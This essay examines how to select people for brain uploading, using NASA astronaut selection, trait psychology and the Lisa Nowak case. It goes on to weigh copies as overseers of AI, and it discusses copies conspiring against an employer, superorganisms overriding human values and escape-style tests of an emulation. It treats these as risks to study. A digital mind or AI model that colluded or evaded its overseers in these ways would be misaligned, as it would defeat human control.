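If copies keep their originals' character, a laboratory can improve its chances of making a trustworthy copy by scanning a trustworthy person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a way to choose that person, based partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts. NASA has been selecting astronauts since 1959, so its experience gives some idea of how well such a method would work.

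### The 2018 proposal

Feygin and colleagues assume that nobody could tell an emulation from the original brain, and that it would therefore start with the person's memories, values and personality. They take for granted all three premises of the argument that traits would carry over. Near the end they admit that nobody knows how much of the self a structural copy would capture, but they think a careless choice would be too dangerous. They also expect the copy's own experiences to change it, so selection can only determine what it is like at the start.

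They think the choice matters so much because they expect the first emulation to become far more intelligent than any human. They compare the choice to choosing a god. If the emulation doesn't become that intelligent, the danger is smaller, but even a copy of ordinary intelligence could do great harm in a powerful job.

For precedents, they consider how countries choose presidents and judges and how the Human Genome Project recruited DNA donors. They reject a popular election. Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space, seems closer to what they want because the first upload would also need technical skill. As in Mercury, their candidates would all volunteer, fall within a set age range (21 to 65 in this case), and train for a long period before the final choice.

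Their ideal candidate is friendly, charitable, optimistic about humanity and averse to conflict. She cares more about other people's welfare than about power or tradition. She understands her own feelings and other people's, and is good at finding new problems as well as solving familiar ones. Spatial reasoning matters less, because they expect engineers to be able to add it with software.

Some of these requirements conflict. A person who avoids conflict might not object when her employer asks her copy to do something wrong. Feygin and colleagues also want the first upload to be an experienced AI researcher, and would prefer to upload a whole team of AI safety researchers. But they exclude everyone who works on the project, and their relatives, because these people might feel pressured to volunteer. In a small field, that could rule out many of the best-qualified candidates.

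They would choose among the volunteers in stages:

1. The laboratory advertises around the world. Applicants give their age, background and medical history, and write a short essay on why they want to be uploaded.
2. The laboratory removes anyone who plainly doesn't qualify, such as people outside the age limits or with a history of brain injury.
3. The rest take tests of personality, values and intelligence. The tests are deliberately long and tedious, to put off people who are not very interested.
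4. A small group lives with the researchers for as long as the budget allows. The researchers watch how the candidates treat one another, teach them useful skills, and make sure they understand what they are agreeing to. Anyone can withdraw.
5. The laboratory chooses one or more of those who remain.

Feygin and colleagues expect the fourth stage to show people as they naturally are. That seems optimistic, because the candidates would know that a form of immortality depended on what the researchers saw. The tedious tests might also favor people who are desperate to be uploaded, who may not make the safest copies.

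### Whom the proposal would exclude

The proposal rules out people with significant brain injuries, strokes or dementia. It also rules out anyone convicted of a violent crime and people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial, narcissistic and borderline personality disorders, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

These categories differ greatly in what they predict. Doctors diagnose antisocial personality disorder partly from a record of lawbreaking, deceit and aggression, so it is reasonable to expect more of the same. By contrast, a 2009 review led by the psychiatrist Seena Fazel found that people with schizophrenia who didn't misuse drugs or alcohol had only about twice the general population's odds of violence. If 2 in 100 people were violent over some period, about 4 in 100 of this group would be. People with schizophrenia who did misuse drugs or alcohol had about nine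 times the general population's odds, and the odds were nearly as high for people who misused them and had no psychosis. Yet the list includes schizophrenia but not drug or alcohol misuse.

Another reason to exclude some of these people is that they would be harder to copy accurately. Someone with bipolar disorder may have been well for years on medication, but her copy would need a model of the drug's effects, and if the builders got that wrong, the copy might become ill. Most people with brain injuries never commit crimes, but an injured brain would be harder to model because builders could rely less on typical values from other brains.

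A conviction for violence predicts further offending, but less so as time passes. The criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura estimated in 2009 how long people first arrested at 18 had to go without another arrest before their risk of one fell to that of other people their age. It was about four years for those arrested for aggravated assault and about eight for robbery. The proposed rule has no time limit, so it would exclude a man of 55 who was convicted after a fight at 19. It would also accept a man who had beaten his wife for years if she had never gone to the police.

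The exclusions would barely lower the ability of the best remaining candidate. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the rules remove 1,000 who are as able on average as the rest. The best of 10,000 people is typically 3.85 standard deviations above average, and the best of 9,000 is typically 3.83. Because the difference is so small, the laboratory might be tempted to exclude any group with a slightly raised risk.

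People excluded because of a diagnosis can fairly object that the laboratory is judging them by what others with the same diagnosis have done. One reply is that nobody has a right to be the first upload, and that everyone else would bear the risk of a bad choice. This is a good reply when a laboratory is choosing one person for an experiment, but it gets weaker as uploading becomes common. Feygin and colleagues think uploading could offer immortality and might one day be the only way to survive. A rule designed for the first upload could then deny millions of people that chance.

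It would be fairer to examine each person, as NASA does. Its psychiatrists interview the finalists individually, and historically they have disqualified only about 2%.

### How NASA selects astronauts

NASA separates two tasks that the 2018 proposal partly combines. Psychiatrists screen out people with a disqualifying disorder, and psychologists then judge which of the healthy candidates would work well in space. Picano and Holland (2024), in *Behavioral health and Performance*, explain that someone can be healthy and still endanger a mission, for example by being arrogant, ignoring instructions or freezing under pressure.

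NASA has not always given both tasks the same weight. The Mercury candidates had about 30 hours of psychiatric examination, including tests under stress. By 1987 this had shrunk to a two-hour interview whose contents depended on the examiner, according to *Psychiatric diagnoses in a group of astronaut applicants*. In 1989 NASA introduced a structured interview to assess suitability, and in 1998 it began rating applicants' suitability for long missions.

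The table shows how few applicants succeed. The figures up to 2017 are from *Behavioral Components of NASA's 2017 Astronaut Selection* (Beven, Holland and colleagues, 2018), and those for 2025 are from NASA's announcement of that year's class (2025).

| Year | Applicants | Finalists | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 (Mercury) | 500 | 18 | 7 | 1.4% |
| 2013 | 6,200 | 49 | 8 | 0.13% |
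| 2017 | 18,357 | 50 | 12 | 0.065% |
| 2025 | More than 8,000 | Not given | 10 | Less than 0.13% |

In 2017, NASA found 11,886 of the applicants qualified and 439 highly qualified. It invited 120 for psychological tests and a first interview with the selection board. The 50 finalists then came back in groups of ten. Psychologists watched them work alone on timed tasks and do team exercises meant to overload them. The candidates also rated one another. A psychologist and a psychiatrist together interviewed each finalist for three and a half hours, and then all the examiners discussed the case. The psychologists looked for six qualities: self-regulation, resilience, teamwork, the ability to live in a small group, practical problem-solving, and the ability to lead and to follow.

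The 2025 selection was similar. *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process*, by the NASA contractor KBR, describes individual exercises in space station mockups and team exercises outdoors.

NASA added the exercises in 2013 because interviews miss some unsuitable candidates. Over two rounds of selection, the psychologists rated 15 finalists as poorly suited to spaceflight, and the preliminary interviews had missed 9 of them. This is good evidence that the exercises change the psychologists' minds, but weaker evidence that the psychologists are right, because Picano and Holland compare the interviews with the psychologists' own final ratings. NASA has selected nobody with a low rating since 2004, so it can't find out how such people would have done in space.

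NASA also keeps checking its astronauts after choosing them. They have a psychological evaluation every year, and on the space station they talk privately with a psychologist or psychiatrist every two weeks. So the agency doesn't have to rely on its original judgment of them being correct.

### Whether personality scores predict good astronauts

A team led by Robert Rose compared astronauts' personalities with their performance, as rated by fellow astronauts and supervisors. The team's 1993 paper, *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness*, found that these ratings were reliable and that the different methods agreed fairly well.

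An early report, *Validation of Astronaut Psychological "Select-In" Criteria*, by Rose, Robert Helmreich and colleagues, found that astronauts with both a strong drive to achieve and good social skills were rated best by their colleagues, who named them most often among the top five and least often among the bottom five.

Rose and colleagues (1994), in *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness*, then studied 65 astronauts and found that five personality scales were related to effectiveness. More effective astronauts tended, for example, to be more agreeable and less impatient or egotistical. Low levels of the undesirable traits appeared only among the most effective astronauts, but high levels appeared at every level of effectiveness. A low impatience score was therefore a good sign, while a high score was little help in predicting effectiveness. If NASA had rejected every impatient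 applicant, it would have lost some excellent astronauts.

Low openness to new ideas and experiences was also related to effectiveness, which should worry anyone who wants to use astronauts as a model for uploads. Low openness might suit someone who has to follow procedures that thousands of engineers have checked, but the first upload would have no such procedures and would need to adapt to a new kind of life.

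The evidence has several weaknesses. Colleagues may rate an agreeable person as more competent than she is. The sample of sixty-five people was small, and if the team tested many scales, a few would have looked relevant by chance. Galarza (1999) later reported that personality and biographical data were related to skills needed on the space station, but that study also relied on ratings, by experts and interviewers, so it didn't show who did well in orbit.

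### What it means to be the best of a thousand

Even a demanding selection process can choose badly if its tests are weak. Suppose a laboratory wants someone very trustworthy and has a test that correlates with trustworthiness at r = 0.3, which is higher than the 0.22 for brain scans predicting fluid intelligence. The laboratory tests many people and keeps the top 1 in 1,000, which is about as selective as NASA.

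If both quantities follow a bell curve, the people who score z standard deviations above average on the test have, on average:

trustworthiness = r × z

Their actual trustworthiness varies around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is about 0.95. The top 1 in 1,000 have an average test score of 3.37, so their average trustworthiness is:

0.3 × 3.37 ≈ 1.0

On average, they are about one standard deviation more trustworthy than the general population. But about 15% of them, or one in seven, are less trustworthy than a typical person, because they fall more than about 1.06 of the group's own standard deviations below its average (1.01 / 0.95). A laboratory that uploaded one of them would be taking that risk even though the person had ranked first out of 1,000. Only about one in twelve of the group would be among the most trustworthy 1% of the population.

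A better test makes a large difference:

| Correlation between test and trait | Average of those selected, in standard deviations | Share who are below the population average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1 in 150 |

The laboratory could improve its test by combining several. If k tests each correlate with the trait at r and make unrelated errors, their average correlates with it at:

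k × r / √(k + k(k − 1)r²)

With six tests and r = 0.3, this is about 0.61, which is a good argument for NASA's mixture of questionnaires, exercises, interviews and ratings by other candidates. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the tests' errors are related. Someone who hides her temper in an interview will probably hide it in a team exercise too. Giving every test to everyone is also expensive. NASA runs its team exercises for only about 50 finalists, so good candidates rejected at earlier stages never take them.

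The same arithmetic helps explain why it is hard to check a test by studying working astronauts. If NASA had chosen them using the test with r = 0.3, they would all have very high scores, and the correlation among them would fall to about 0.08. In a study of 65 people, a correlation usually has to be about 0.24 to be statistically significant. So the test could be useful for choosing among applicants and still look worthless in a study of the people it had chosen.

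### An astronaut who became an offender

NASA selected Lisa Nowak, a US Navy officer, in April 1996. According to NASA's biography of her (2016), she completed two years of training and evaluation, then worked on robotics and as the main communicator between Mission Control and crews in orbit. In July 2006 she spent almost 13 days in space on a space shuttle mission.

In February 2007, police arrested Nowak after she confronted another woman in a parking lot at Orlando's airport. A Florida appeal court's opinion, *State v. Nowak* (Lawson, 2008), says that she had traveled from Texas to accost the woman with pepper spray, wearing a disguise and carrying a BB pistol, a steel mallet and a knife, among other things. The judges thought these facts clearly indicated planning, and they allowed prosecutors to use what the police had found in her car. They agreed that prosecutors couldn't use her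 statements to the police, because she hadn't validly waived her rights or spoken voluntarily. The court did not decide whether she was guilty.

The original charges included attempted kidnapping. In 2009, Nowak pleaded guilty to reduced charges of felony burglary of a car and misdemeanor battery, as CBS News' *Astronaut Pleads Guilty to Attacking Rival* reports. She apologized in court. The judge considered her background and lack of a criminal record, and sentenced her to a year's probation and the two days in jail she had already served, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-astronaut pleads guilty in attack on romantic rival*.

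Nowak is one of 370 astronaut candidates NASA has recruited since 1959, so her case doesn't show that its selection fails. She also joined two years before NASA began rating applicants' suitability for long missions, and long before it added the team exercises. But her case shows that one person can be both an astronaut and an offender. The two originals in the earlier example, whom a laboratory might want to tell apart, could therefore be the same woman at different dates.

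The date of the scan therefore matters. In August 2006, a laboratory that followed the 2018 proposal would have found an experienced astronaut with no criminal record. After her plea, the laboratory would probably have excluded her, although that depends on whether it counted misdemeanor battery as a violent crime. A copy from August 2006 would remember the flight but not the attack, and it would be innocent, like the copy of the offender made before he killed his neighbor.

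Nobody can tell from these records whether the copy would also have been safe. Nowak may already have been disposed in 2006 to act as she did, but not yet have met the circumstances that led to it, and a faithful copy would then have shared that disposition. Or the events of the following months may have changed her, in which case the copy would have started without the disposition. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to choose between explanations like these.

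### Traits and situations

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality tests are poor at predicting what someone will do in a particular situation. He found that correlations between test scores and behavior rarely exceeded about 0.3, the figure used in the calculation above. Part of his evidence was a 1920s study in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between a child's honesty in one kind of test and in another was only about 0.23.

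The philosopher John Doris drew a stronger conclusion in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that few people have broad traits such as honesty or courage that show in every kind of situation. He thinks people have narrower traits, such as honesty in exams or courage at sea. He points to experiments in which a small change in circumstances had a large effect on behaviour. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late.

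In Doris's view, NASA had learned that Nowak was calm and cooperative in training and in orbit, but it was a mistake to predict from this how she would behave in a private crisis.

The psychologist William Fleeson replied by separating single acts from averages. In studies he published in 2001, people recorded how they were behaving several times a day for about two weeks. Each person's behavior varied a great deal, so someone who was usually outgoing was often quiet. But people's averages hardly changed from one set of days to another. A standard formula shows how both findings can be true. If behavior on one occasion correlates with behavior on another at r, then the averages of two sets of n occasions correlate at:

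n × r / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and n = 50, this is about 0.93. So a laboratory could know fairly accurately how a candidate behaves over a month, even if it knew very little about what she will do this afternoon. Mischel's low correlations are therefore consistent with people having lasting traits that a copy could keep.

Fleeson's reply is convincing about traits such as sociability but less reassuring about high-stakes roles. A person's average behavior can be very stable even if they do something terrible once in ten years. His participants were also describing their own ordinary behavior, and few of them would have been tempted to do serious harm during those two weeks. Nowak's case doesn't fit neatly with the idea of a stable average and an occasional bad moment either, because the court saw signs of a plan.

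This dispute is about how much researchers can learn by testing the astronaut in a laboratory, which depends on how closely the tests resemble the life her copy will lead. It gives no reason to think a copy would lose its original's traits. If she is brave only in a cockpit, a faithful copy will be too.

### Circumstances no human has known

A copy might have no body, think much faster than the people around it, and know that its owner could switch it off or run another copy. No human has lived like this. The averages Fleeson measured come from ordinary human situations, so they may not predict a copy's behavior well. They would predict it even less well if Doris is right that small changes in circumstances greatly affect how people behave.

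Mischel came to think that people are consistent in how they react to particular kinds of situation. In the 1990s, he and Yuichi Shoda found such patterns in children at a summer camp. One child regularly became aggressive when other children teased him but not when adults warned him, and another did the reverse. Two such children could have the same average level of aggression. A faithful copy would keep these patterns, but an observer can learn them only by seeing the person in each kind of situation.

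Even perfect copying would leave it uncertain how the copy would cope with life in a computer. The copy would react exactly as the astronaut would have if she had found herself there, but nobody else knows how she would react, and she may not know either. A laboratory that chose her for her composure in space would be guessing that it would last in a computer.

As a partial remedy, the laboratory could adapt NASA's team exercises. Before choosing anyone, it could have the candidates spend months in a virtual world, with few human visitors and long delays in every conversation, and watch how this affected their tempers and judgment. This would probably be more informative than a personality questionnaire. Unlike the copy, though, the candidates would know that they could take off the headset and go home.

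## Teams of copies in high-stakes roles

A laboratory with one good copy of the astronaut could run a hundred. It might give them a high-stakes role, meaning one in which a single holder's mistake or bad faith could gravely harm many people. Examples include guarding dangerous viruses and checking whether a new AI system is safe to release. A hundred copies of a trustworthy woman would be safer in some ways than a hundred strangers, but they would also share all her weaknesses.

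### Why copies might make good colleagues

If the astronaut's copy is faithful, her record over years of training and flight is a guide to how it and all its duplicates would behave. That gives an employer more evidence than the few interviews and references used to hire a stranger. The copy would also have motives that people understand. It would want respect, miss its friends and dislike seeing anyone hurt.

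Copies of one person might also work together unusually well. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict an economy run by emulations, or "ems". Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* summarizes what he expects ems to be like. Employers would scan a few exceptionally able and hard-working people and copy them in huge numbers, until copies of about a thousand people made up most of the workforce. An employer would usually order a copy for a particular job, and the copy would retire or end when the job was finished. Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan and expects its members to trust one another, since many of them would have had identical memories until recently.

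Oesterheld imagines making 19 copies of an em and having all 20 play a game in which they can give money to one another. Suppose each player has $10 and can give it up so that each of the other 19 receives $1. Whatever the others do, a player is $10 better off keeping the money. But if she expects the others to decide as she does, because they think as she does, she is choosing between everyone having $10 and everyone having $19. Ordinary people rarely have grounds to expect others to decide so much like themselves.

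In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favor groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He calls these groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for ant colonies. A member might accept deletion once its work was done, confident that others like it would carry on. Shulman thinks superorganisms could help solve problems that require worldwide cooperation, but could also become powerful enough to override human values.

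The qualities that make the astronaut's copies good colleagues would also make them good conspirators. Human plots often fail because somebody has doubts and talks. If one copy decided that its employer had to be stopped, it could guess whether the others would join by considering what it would do in their place.

### Copies as a route to safer AI

Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control see copies of trusted people as a safer alternative. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 assessment that estimated the cost of running a copy, considers several versions of this. A laboratory could copy good safety researchers and run the copies at high speed. It could gradually make a copy of a decent person more intelligent, hoping that the copy would stay decent as it became superhuman. Or, more modestly, it could study a copy as a working example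 of human values.

The assessment is skeptical of all of them. Researchers can already interview and test living people without destroying their brains. Small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, so a large increase in intelligence might alter it far more. Even without enhancement, copying errors could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

It also doubts that a copy would be more trustworthy than an AI system, because developers can see more of what happens inside an AI and will have put far more effort into testing it. That seems fair for the first copies, whose builders could record every simulated neuron but would have trouble interpreting the recordings. But a new AI system lacks the astronaut's decades of observed conduct. How useful that record is depends on how closely the copy's job resembles anything she did in those decades.

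### People with human motives can be dangerous

Researchers call an AI aligned if its goals fit the interests of the people it affects. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, argues that digital copies of humans would not be aligned, because having human desires is different from caring about other people's. Stalin's human desires did not make Soviet citizens safer. Societies need locks and police even though burglars have only human abilities. The essay adds that very few autocrats have governed in their citizens' interests, though it grants that the people who become autocrats may not be typical.

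The astronaut is not like Stalin, but her record contains little evidence of what she would do if nobody could stop her. She built it while she had superiors, colleagues who could refuse to help her, and laws that applied to her.

One reply is to upload many different people and let them restrain one another, as people do now. That could work while they have roughly equal power. In the essay's example, though, a copy that has raised its IQ to 1,000 meets a ruthless one that has reached 10,000. IQ scores that high have no real meaning, but the first copy would struggle to restrain the second. The essay concludes that uploading needs an aligned AI, more intelligent than any copy, to enforce the law. On this view, people could not use uploading to avoid AI alignment, because they would have to solve it first.

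This conclusion is much more convincing for enhanced copies than for ordinary ones. A copy that is as intelligent as the astronaut, runs at about human speed, and doesn't control its own hardware might need little more supervision than she did.

### Who would volunteer first

Early scans would destroy the brain, and some would probably fail. Healthy people who volunteered anyway would tend to be unusually tolerant of risk. That wouldn't automatically disqualify them, since someone reckless with her own life may still be careful with other people's, but a laboratory would want to know about it. Screening like NASA's might exclude some of the worst candidates.

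A laboratory could instead scan people who had arranged to have their brains preserved after death. They would not have had to give up years of healthy life. But nobody could test them beforehand, so the laboratory would have no good record to check the copies against.

Attempts to make a copy more intelligent would select for another worrying trait, a willingness to have damaged copies of oneself created. Nobody understands brains well enough to design a better one, so the builders might make random changes to many copies, keep those that scored best on tests, and repeat. Most random changes would make a brain worse, so this method would create many psychologically damaged copies, and only a person who could accept that would agree to have their brain used as the starting point.

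The tests would also protect nothing except what they measured. Suppose each round had a 99% chance of leaving the copy's honesty intact. The chance that it survived 100 rounds would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The builders could leave long gaps between rounds to give the improved copies time to look for damage and refine the method. Or they could stop once the copies were slightly more intelligent than any human and ask them to design a safe AI. Either plan requires patience from everyone who has the technology, because a competitor who skipped the checks would move faster.

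There is still a case for preferring a modified human to an AI built from nothing. The copy starts with human values and may lose only some of them, so a complete disaster might be less likely. But if a very powerful copy lost its restraint and kept its grudges, it might be worse than a being with no interest in people.

### How a faithful copy might change

Even an unmodified copy could change because of the life it led. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the first copies could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, a colleague's one-minute answer would feel like five minutes, and a ten-year posting like fifty years. Other copies running at the same speed could provide company, but if they were all copies of the astronaut, she would spend those decades among people who already agreed with her.

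Power might change a copy too. If the people around it depended on its judgment and rarely contradicted it, it might gradually stop expecting to be wrong. The copy's own approval of the change would not be very reassuring, because people judge how their values have developed by the values they have now, and they generally approve.

The laboratory could limit the copy's drift to a single day by restarting it every morning from the same saved state, but the copy would then remember nothing from earlier days. It could read notes from earlier runs, though it might pick up a mistaken belief or a grievance from them.

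Restarting would also preserve any weakness the copy had at the start. A con artist who deceived it with a story on Monday could probably deceive it with the same story on Tuesday. If he stole a copy, he could try thousands of stories on it in private and use the best one on the copies at work.

For longer runs, overseers could use the saved state as a baseline. Once a month, they could give the same dilemmas to the working copy and a fresh copy, and investigate if the answers began to differ. This would detect changes caused by experience or by faulty update rules, but it would not show which was responsible.

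### Three reviewers with one weakness

Suppose three reviewers decide whether a laboratory may send out an engineered virus, and any one of them can stop it. Each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of dangerous viruses. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve a dangerous virus is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

The three reviewers could instead be identical copies of the astronaut, started from the same state and reading the same file. If anything that fools one copy fools them all, the chance that all three are fooled is 0.05, or 1 in 20, the same as for a single copy.

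Real copies would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because brains are noisy and a faithful emulation would be noisy too. Let q be the chance that a copy wrongly approves a particular virus. Some viruses are harder to judge than others, so q varies from case to case. If only random noise makes the copies differ, then:

chance that all three fail = average of q³ over all cases

The average of q is 5% in every row of this table, but the chance that all the copies fail is very different.

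| How a copy's mistakes arise | All three fail | All five fail, in a team of five |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 5% chance of failing in every case | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| It has a 50% chance of failing in one case out of 10, and never fails in the rest | 1 in 80 | 1 in 320 |
| It always fails in one case out of 20, and never fails in the rest | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

A team of copies can guard against one another's momentary lapses, but they share the same blind spots. If an astronaut sometimes misreads a number when she is tired, a second copy of her will probably catch the error. If she trusts any document that looks as if it came from mission control, all her copies will trust the same forgery.

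Different people's mistakes are not fully independent either. Three biologists who trained in the same department may all overlook the same danger, so 1 in 8,000 is a best case for them as well. But a laboratory can choose people with different training and temperaments. It can make copies of one person differ somewhat, for example by telling one to assume the file is a fake, but it can't give them different pasts.

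Building a team from copies of one person raises the chance that every member is less trustworthy than average, but lowers the chance that at least one member is. In the earlier example of a weak selection test, about one in seven of the people who ranked first out of 1,000 were less trustworthy than average. If a laboratory makes three copies of one top-ranked person, there is a 1 in 7 chance that the whole team is below average. If it instead makes one copy each of three people selected separately, the chance that all three are below average is only about 1 in 300, but the chance that at least one is rises to about 37%.

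Three different people are much safer than three copies of one person if a dangerous action requires everyone's agreement. But when any member could cause a catastrophe alone, the copies are safer, because each additional person is another chance of having chosen badly.

Laboratories would have a financial incentive to use copies of one person. The 2026 assessment suggests that scanning a human brain would cost on the order of $1 billion, whereas duplicating an existing copy requires only more hardware.

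### Whether the safeguards would wrong the copies

It would usually be wrong to subject a person to staged temptations, constant monitoring or repeated restarts. Bradley and Saad (2025) develop this objection in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* through the story of Emma, a fictional emulation.

In the story, a company creates Emma in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind barely holds together for the equivalent of several million years, then resembles a dream or psychosis for about another million before she can think clearly. The company then tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and gives her fake opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Eventually it sells her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

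Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It:

- creates her for its own purposes
- destroys many versions of her
- makes her suffer
- deceives her
- brainwashes her
- keeps her under surveillance
- exploits her labor
- confines her
- stunts her abilities
- denies her any political voice

They argue that anyone who tests an emulation that may have experiences must avoid or justify each of these wrongs. They don't claim that Emma's treatment is typical or that ethical testing is impossible. There may also be harms that no human can imagine, because an emulation's mind could differ from ours.

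A faithful copy of the astronaut would avoid some of this. It would begin as a coherent adult, so nobody would have to assemble its mind by trial and error, and nobody would need to rewrite its values if hers were good. But the builders would still have to test it in about 30,000 emergencies to show that it very rarely panics. In many of these, the copy would have to believe it might die, and the builders would then erase the experience and start again.

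It is harder to say whether erasing a run amounts to killing someone. If a run lasts ten minutes and a nearly identical copy carries on, someone who agrees with Parfit could see the loss as similar to forgetting those ten minutes. Bradley and Saad reply that deleting a whole copy leaves nothing of that individual, and that common sense treats destroying a person as a serious wrong. Their view is most persuasive for long runs, in which a copy has made its own friends and plans. But fear is bad for a copy even in a short run.

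The astronaut could agree to the tests before her scan without knowing when each deception would come, just as pilots accept surprise drills. On the biological view of identity, however, she would be consenting on behalf of someone else. On any view, the copy might change its mind. If the testers responded to a refusal by restarting the copy and asking again until it said yes, that answer would hardly count as consent.

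Bradley and Saad consider several other defenses:

- **Compensation.** The company could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that having supported a colleague's pay raise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Pleasure for a later version of Emma also does nothing for one that the company has deleted.
- **Self-defense.** The company could say that it deletes Emma because she is dangerous. But it chose to create the danger, and it deletes many versions that are too confused to threaten anyone.
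- **Competition.** The company could say that a crueler rival would otherwise get there first. If every company reasons like this, together they create the race they are afraid of.
- **Willing servants.** The company could design Emma to enjoy her work. Bradley and Saad reply that it can't build in her values from the start, so it would have to mistreat her in order to produce the willingness that is supposed to excuse the mistreatment.

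Saving old versions instead of deleting them would avoid destroying anyone, but the company would accumulate people it had promised to run one day. Political rights would also be a problem, because a person could win an election by duplicating herself if each copy had a vote. *3. Uploading* proposes giving each original person one vote, divided among that person's copies.

A laboratory could reduce the harm by beginning with mild stress, stopping when the copy asked, and continuing any run that the copy didn't want to end. This would produce weaker evidence, because the laboratory would learn less about how copies behave when terrified.

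### Whether copies could arrive in time

Copies can make the development of AI safer only if they exist while people are still deciding how to develop it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers it unlikely that they will arrive in time. It quotes Schons's rough guess that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if models with under a million neurons succeed first. Schons thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The paper takes him to mean a generic brain with fixed synapses, not one that keeps somebody's personality. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10.

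AGI would speed up the work on emulation, but it couldn't make tissue grow or chemicals soak in much faster. The assessment estimates these times for the main steps after AGI arrives:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning and emulating a mouse brain, then checking its behavior | 2–4 months |
| Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

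The steps mostly have to happen in sequence. Laboratory-grown neurons, for example, need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. According to the assessment, the whole process would take about six months if nearly everything went right, and could easily take more than a year. AI would keep improving during that time.

Its hardware estimate starts from a fairly detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments. Running this at human speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of the relevant kind, so the model would need about 200,000 chips. Several adjustments follow:

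1. The chips would spend much of their time fetching data from memory, which raises the number to between 400,000 and 1 million.
2. Synapses that can learn over the long term roughly double the computing.
3. Most neurons are silent at any given moment. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it makes the program 10 to 50 times faster.
4. Less precise numbers double the speed again.

After these changes, the main limit is memory. The synapses' current state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes. The assessment's estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 chips per copy, but its own memory figures imply about 37,500 to 62,500, so most of the estimated range apparently depends on storing the synapses more compactly.

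If a copy needed 20,000 chips, the assessment's central figure, and each chip cost $2 an hour, the copy would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or about $350 million a year. A team of three would cost over $1 billion a year. Even if a copy ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

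More chips would not make a copy much faster. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. To run at ten times human speed, they would have to finish each step in 10 microseconds, but the calculations alone take about 11. The chips also need time to exchange data, which lowers the practical limit to about five times human speed.

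By these figures, Hanson's economy is not possible in the near future. The assessment uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and 1% of those chips could run about 50 copies. A million copies would need 20 billion chips. The same costs would limit how much suffering a careless company could cause. Emma's testing before her limited release includes about 10 million years of experience, and running that much would cost roughly $700 trillion at these prices. Computing may be far cheaper by 2080, when her story takes place.

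The assessment's author produced the estimates with help from the AI model Claude and describes them as rough. Simpler models of neurons might be good enough, which would cut the cost, while a copy that needed detailed chemistry would cost more. Engineers might also train a smaller program to imitate an expensive copy. The author thinks this program could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behavior but doubts it would capture how a person develops over years. It would also be a simulation rather than a copy, so there would be much less reason to trust it.

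A team that prevented a catastrophe might be worth a billion dollars a year. But copies would be worth that much only where speed, numbers or the ability to be restarted gave them an advantage over living people. Otherwise, the original people would do the same work with the same values for far less.

The assessment thinks copies would be most useful if countries agreed to halt AI development until copies were ready. It gives a 10% chance that copies would be useful at all and, if so, a 10% chance that political conditions would allow a halt. It also estimates that spending $100 million now would make copies available only about 0.3 months sooner. That would matter only if the halt collapsed within that short period. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and copies take T months to build, the chance that arriving Δ months earlier makes the difference is about:

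h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, and even then it is under 1% for T = 12 and Δ = 0.3. The two 10% figures are guesses, but the formula's result doesn't depend on them.

### Whether the research itself is dangerous

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that trying to build copies would make the danger from AI worse. Long before a project could emulate a whole person, it could reproduce parts of the brain, including some of the processes people use to learn and solve problems. AI developers could use those discoveries to build more powerful systems. People would face the added danger years before they had any trustworthy copies, and they would never have such copies if the project stalled.

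Shortcuts could make this worse. If builders couldn't measure how some neurons behaved, they might train that part of the model until the whole model performed well. Finding something that works is easier than finding what a particular person's brain does, so the result could be very capable but have little of that person's character.

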